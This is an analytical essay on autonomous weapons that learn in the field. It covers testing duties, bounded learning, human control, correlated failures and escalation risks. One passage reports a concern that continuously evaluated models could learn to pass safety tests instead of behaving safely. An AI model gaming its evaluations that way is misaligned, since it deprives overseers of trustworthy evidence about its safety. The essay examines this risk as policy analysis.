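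An army in a hurry may cut its tests. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have a moral duty to test such weapons rigorously before using them. It also argues that states should not develop these weapons in a way that creates a security dilemma, in which one state's preparations frighten its rivals into arming too and push them to skip their own tests. Two armies that each retrain their weapons in response to the other could easily create that pressure.

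A military can also save time without cutting tests if, before a war, it agrees with its lawyers which updates need no new review and builds a library of test images. The case for batch retraining therefore depends heavily on such preparations.

### Bounded in-service learning

The strongest recent evidence for limited learning in the field comes from robots. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, led by the company Skylark Labs, tests the design with a frozen core and a separate memory for new experiences. When the robots stored successful cases that differed slightly from their training, their success rate on a varied series of tasks rose from 74.0% to 87.9%.

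When the machines learned a series of tasks in simulation, their performance on earlier tasks fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. A weapon built this way could adapt without a radio link and without changing its tested core.

This success is hard to carry over to target recognition, where a weapon usually has no reliable sign of success to learn from. The design also excludes entirely new situations, such as a new enemy vehicle, and the correction of failures found in the field, such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

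Bounds on learning are also still immature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers the same problem in language models. It suggests requiring a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state, logging what the model learns, and separating the parts that may change from the parts that must stay stable. According to the paper, none of these measures is fully developed.

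It also warns that continuous evaluation could teach a model to pass the tests instead of behaving safely. A military could avoid this by testing copies of the model and then discarding them, so the weapons in use never learn from the tests. But it would need up-to-date copies from the front, and jamming could prevent it from getting them.

### No autonomous engagement in unpredictable conditions

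Without an estimate of how quickly conditions are changing, nobody can fill in the table or put a bound on the failure rate. The cautious response is to require a person to choose each target until someone has tested the weapon in the new conditions. The ICRC compares using unpredictable weapons to "blind firing" and would ban them altogether.

An advantage of this position is that it doesn't require solving the technical problem first. It also gives militaries a reason to test their autonomous weapons in difficult conditions, since they couldn't otherwise use the weapons there.

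Critics can reply that human control may not be possible, or may be no safer. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, and an operator watching a blurred picture may approve whatever the software suggests. "Unpredictable" is also a matter of degree, since no war is fully predictable. A military could make the rule workable by listing measurable limits before a mission, such as the region, season and viewing angle, and withdrawing the weapon's permission to fire outside them.

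*AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from the American research organisation CNA, argues that common fears behind such restrictions either are about capabilities that did not yet exist or ignore that militaries use weapons as one part of a larger process for deciding on and applying force. It therefore considers the real risk low. The report was published before armies used learned targeting models on a large scale in Ukraine. Its argument is also weaker for a weapon that has lost its radio link, because the people in the larger process can no longer correct the weapon.

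For now, each military will decide for itself whether its weapons keep a validated model or keep learning. At the review conference in November 2026, states asked the UN expert group to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, as Jurist reports. They put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but the United States preferred voluntary norms.

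### Fixed recognition with adaptive navigation

A military can make this choice separately for each part of a weapon. On an armed aircraft, for example, it could fix the model that recognises targets and let the one that steers adapt to wind, damage or a lost satellite signal. Steering suits learning better because the aircraft can measure whether it held its course, and a bad turn usually does less harm than striking a bus mistaken for a target.

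The US used its LUCAS drone against Iran in February 2026. The drone flies itself towards a target and explodes on impact, according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but that doesn't mean its software learns in flight. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

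However, a navigation model that keeps learning can invalidate a recognition model that hasn't changed, because the route determines what the camera sees. If a drone learns to fly lower to avoid strong wind, it will see vehicles more from the side. In Shaya's radar experiments, even a 15° change in viewing angle made recognition much less accurate.

Engineers could prevent this by restricting the drone's attack, but not its flight to the target, to heights, angles and speeds that testers have covered. The software that checks those limits would also have to stay fixed and have a reliable source of position, because a drone that has learned a false map could otherwise leave its permitted area without triggering the check.

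Another hybrid would let the weapon learn only to hold fire. The weapon would attack only if both a fixed model and a learning model classified the object as a target. Suppose that with the fixed model alone, the weapon would fire at 95 of 100 tanks and 5 of 100 buses, and that the learning model blocks 10 of those attacks on tanks and 3 on buses. The weapon would then fire at 85 tanks and 2 buses. Even if the enemy corrupted the learning model, the weapon could not fire at more than 5 of the buses in that group.

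The enemy could still teach the weapon to ignore tanks. A munition that ignores a tank may keep searching and encounter more buses, so wrongful strikes could increase even though the fixed model never changes. For a system that defends a ship, learning to hold fire could be fatal.

### One failure across a whole force

A failure rate that seems tolerable for one weapon can be dangerous for a large force. Suppose a military sends out 1,000 weapons and each has a 1% chance of failing. On average ten will fail, whether or not the failures share a cause. If the failures are independent, the number will usually be close to ten, and more than 20 will fail in fewer than one in 500 such missions. If all the failures have a single shared cause, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will.

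Weapons with identical models are more likely to fail together, because a decoy that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others. If 1,000 weapons each fail independently 0.9% of the time, and there is also a 0.1% chance that something disables all of them, the average number of failures is about ten, the same as if each failed independently 1% of the time. But the chance of losing all 1,000 is about one in a thousand, whereas with fully independent failures it would be practically zero.

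Ordinary testing provides little evidence about shared failures. If testers try 3,000 identical weapons in one desert on one day, they get 3,000 trials of faults in individual weapons but only one trial of that day's conditions. To show that fewer than one campaign in a thousand would suffer a shared failure, they would need about 3,000 independent campaigns.

Scharre (2016) warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* of "large numbers of autonomous weapons failing simultaneously", in a passage that Gizmodo quotes. He also raised the possibility of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack their own side because of hacking, enemy manipulation or an unexpected interaction. These are scenarios, not estimates of how often such failures would happen.

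The Patriot's attacks on two friendly aircraft show why operators need to be able to stop a weapon. Defense One (2015) notes that American operators were beside the system and could switch it off before it hit more. A software "kill switch" on a distant weapon works only if the radio link survives and the weapon still responds. The article compares the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices, although exchanges can halt trading and an army can't undo a missile strike.

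A military can limit the damage from a shared failure by launching weapons in small groups and checking the results before sending more. If each group has 50 weapons, the failure would affect 50 instead of 1,000. This requires someone to see the results quickly, and it gives up the advantage of attacking all at once. Shared failures are at least easier to notice than independent ones, since ten mistakes scattered among 1,000 strikes could pass as ordinary accidents.

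Weapons that learn separately could still all make the same mistake if the enemy used the same deception everywhere.

### Escalation and false alarms

Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous patrol in a tense border area mistaking warning shots for an attack and returning fire, or recommending doing so. If the other side's weapons also respond automatically, the fighting could escalate before either government understands what started it. Testers can't properly rehearse such an exchange because neither side will share its model with the other. Even a stolen copy would soon be out of date if both models keep learning in service.

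No one has data on how learned weapons would behave in a war between great powers, because no such war has taken place since militaries began using them. The war in Ukraine has produced millions of images, but mostly of a land war between two particular armies. Developers of a model for a war in the Pacific would have to train it on data from exercises and simulators and on peacetime pictures of ships. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that uncertainty about the weapons could lead governments to overestimate what rivals can do and spend more to keep up, or to look for a conflict in which to test their own weapons.

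Two Cold War false alarms are the closest precedents for a warning system that fails in conditions its designers had not allowed for. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after detecting the Moon rising over Norway. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he knew the system was new. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

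In both cases, people used knowledge that the sensor did not have. They also had good reason to think an attack unlikely. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. False alarms are therefore most convincing during a crisis, when a mistaken response would be most dangerous. A fixed system would have this problem too, but a system that kept learning during the crisis could also change its false alarm rate, and the officers would no longer know how much to trust its alarms.

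The precedents support only a limited conclusion. Neither system relied on a modern learned model or could fire a weapon. A mistaken drone strike is also much less serious than a report of a nuclear attack, and such incidents have often not led to war. However, the historical record is biased towards false alarms that ended safely, because one that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to investigate it.

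Any estimate of the risk of a major war would be mostly guesswork. A weapon's mistake could lead to one through four steps: the weapon fires wrongly in a crisis, people fail to stop it, the other side retaliates, and both governments let the fighting spread. If each step has a 10% chance, given the steps before it, the overall chance is one in 10,000. At 30% per step, it is about one in 120, roughly eighty times as high, and there is no good evidence for choosing between those figures.
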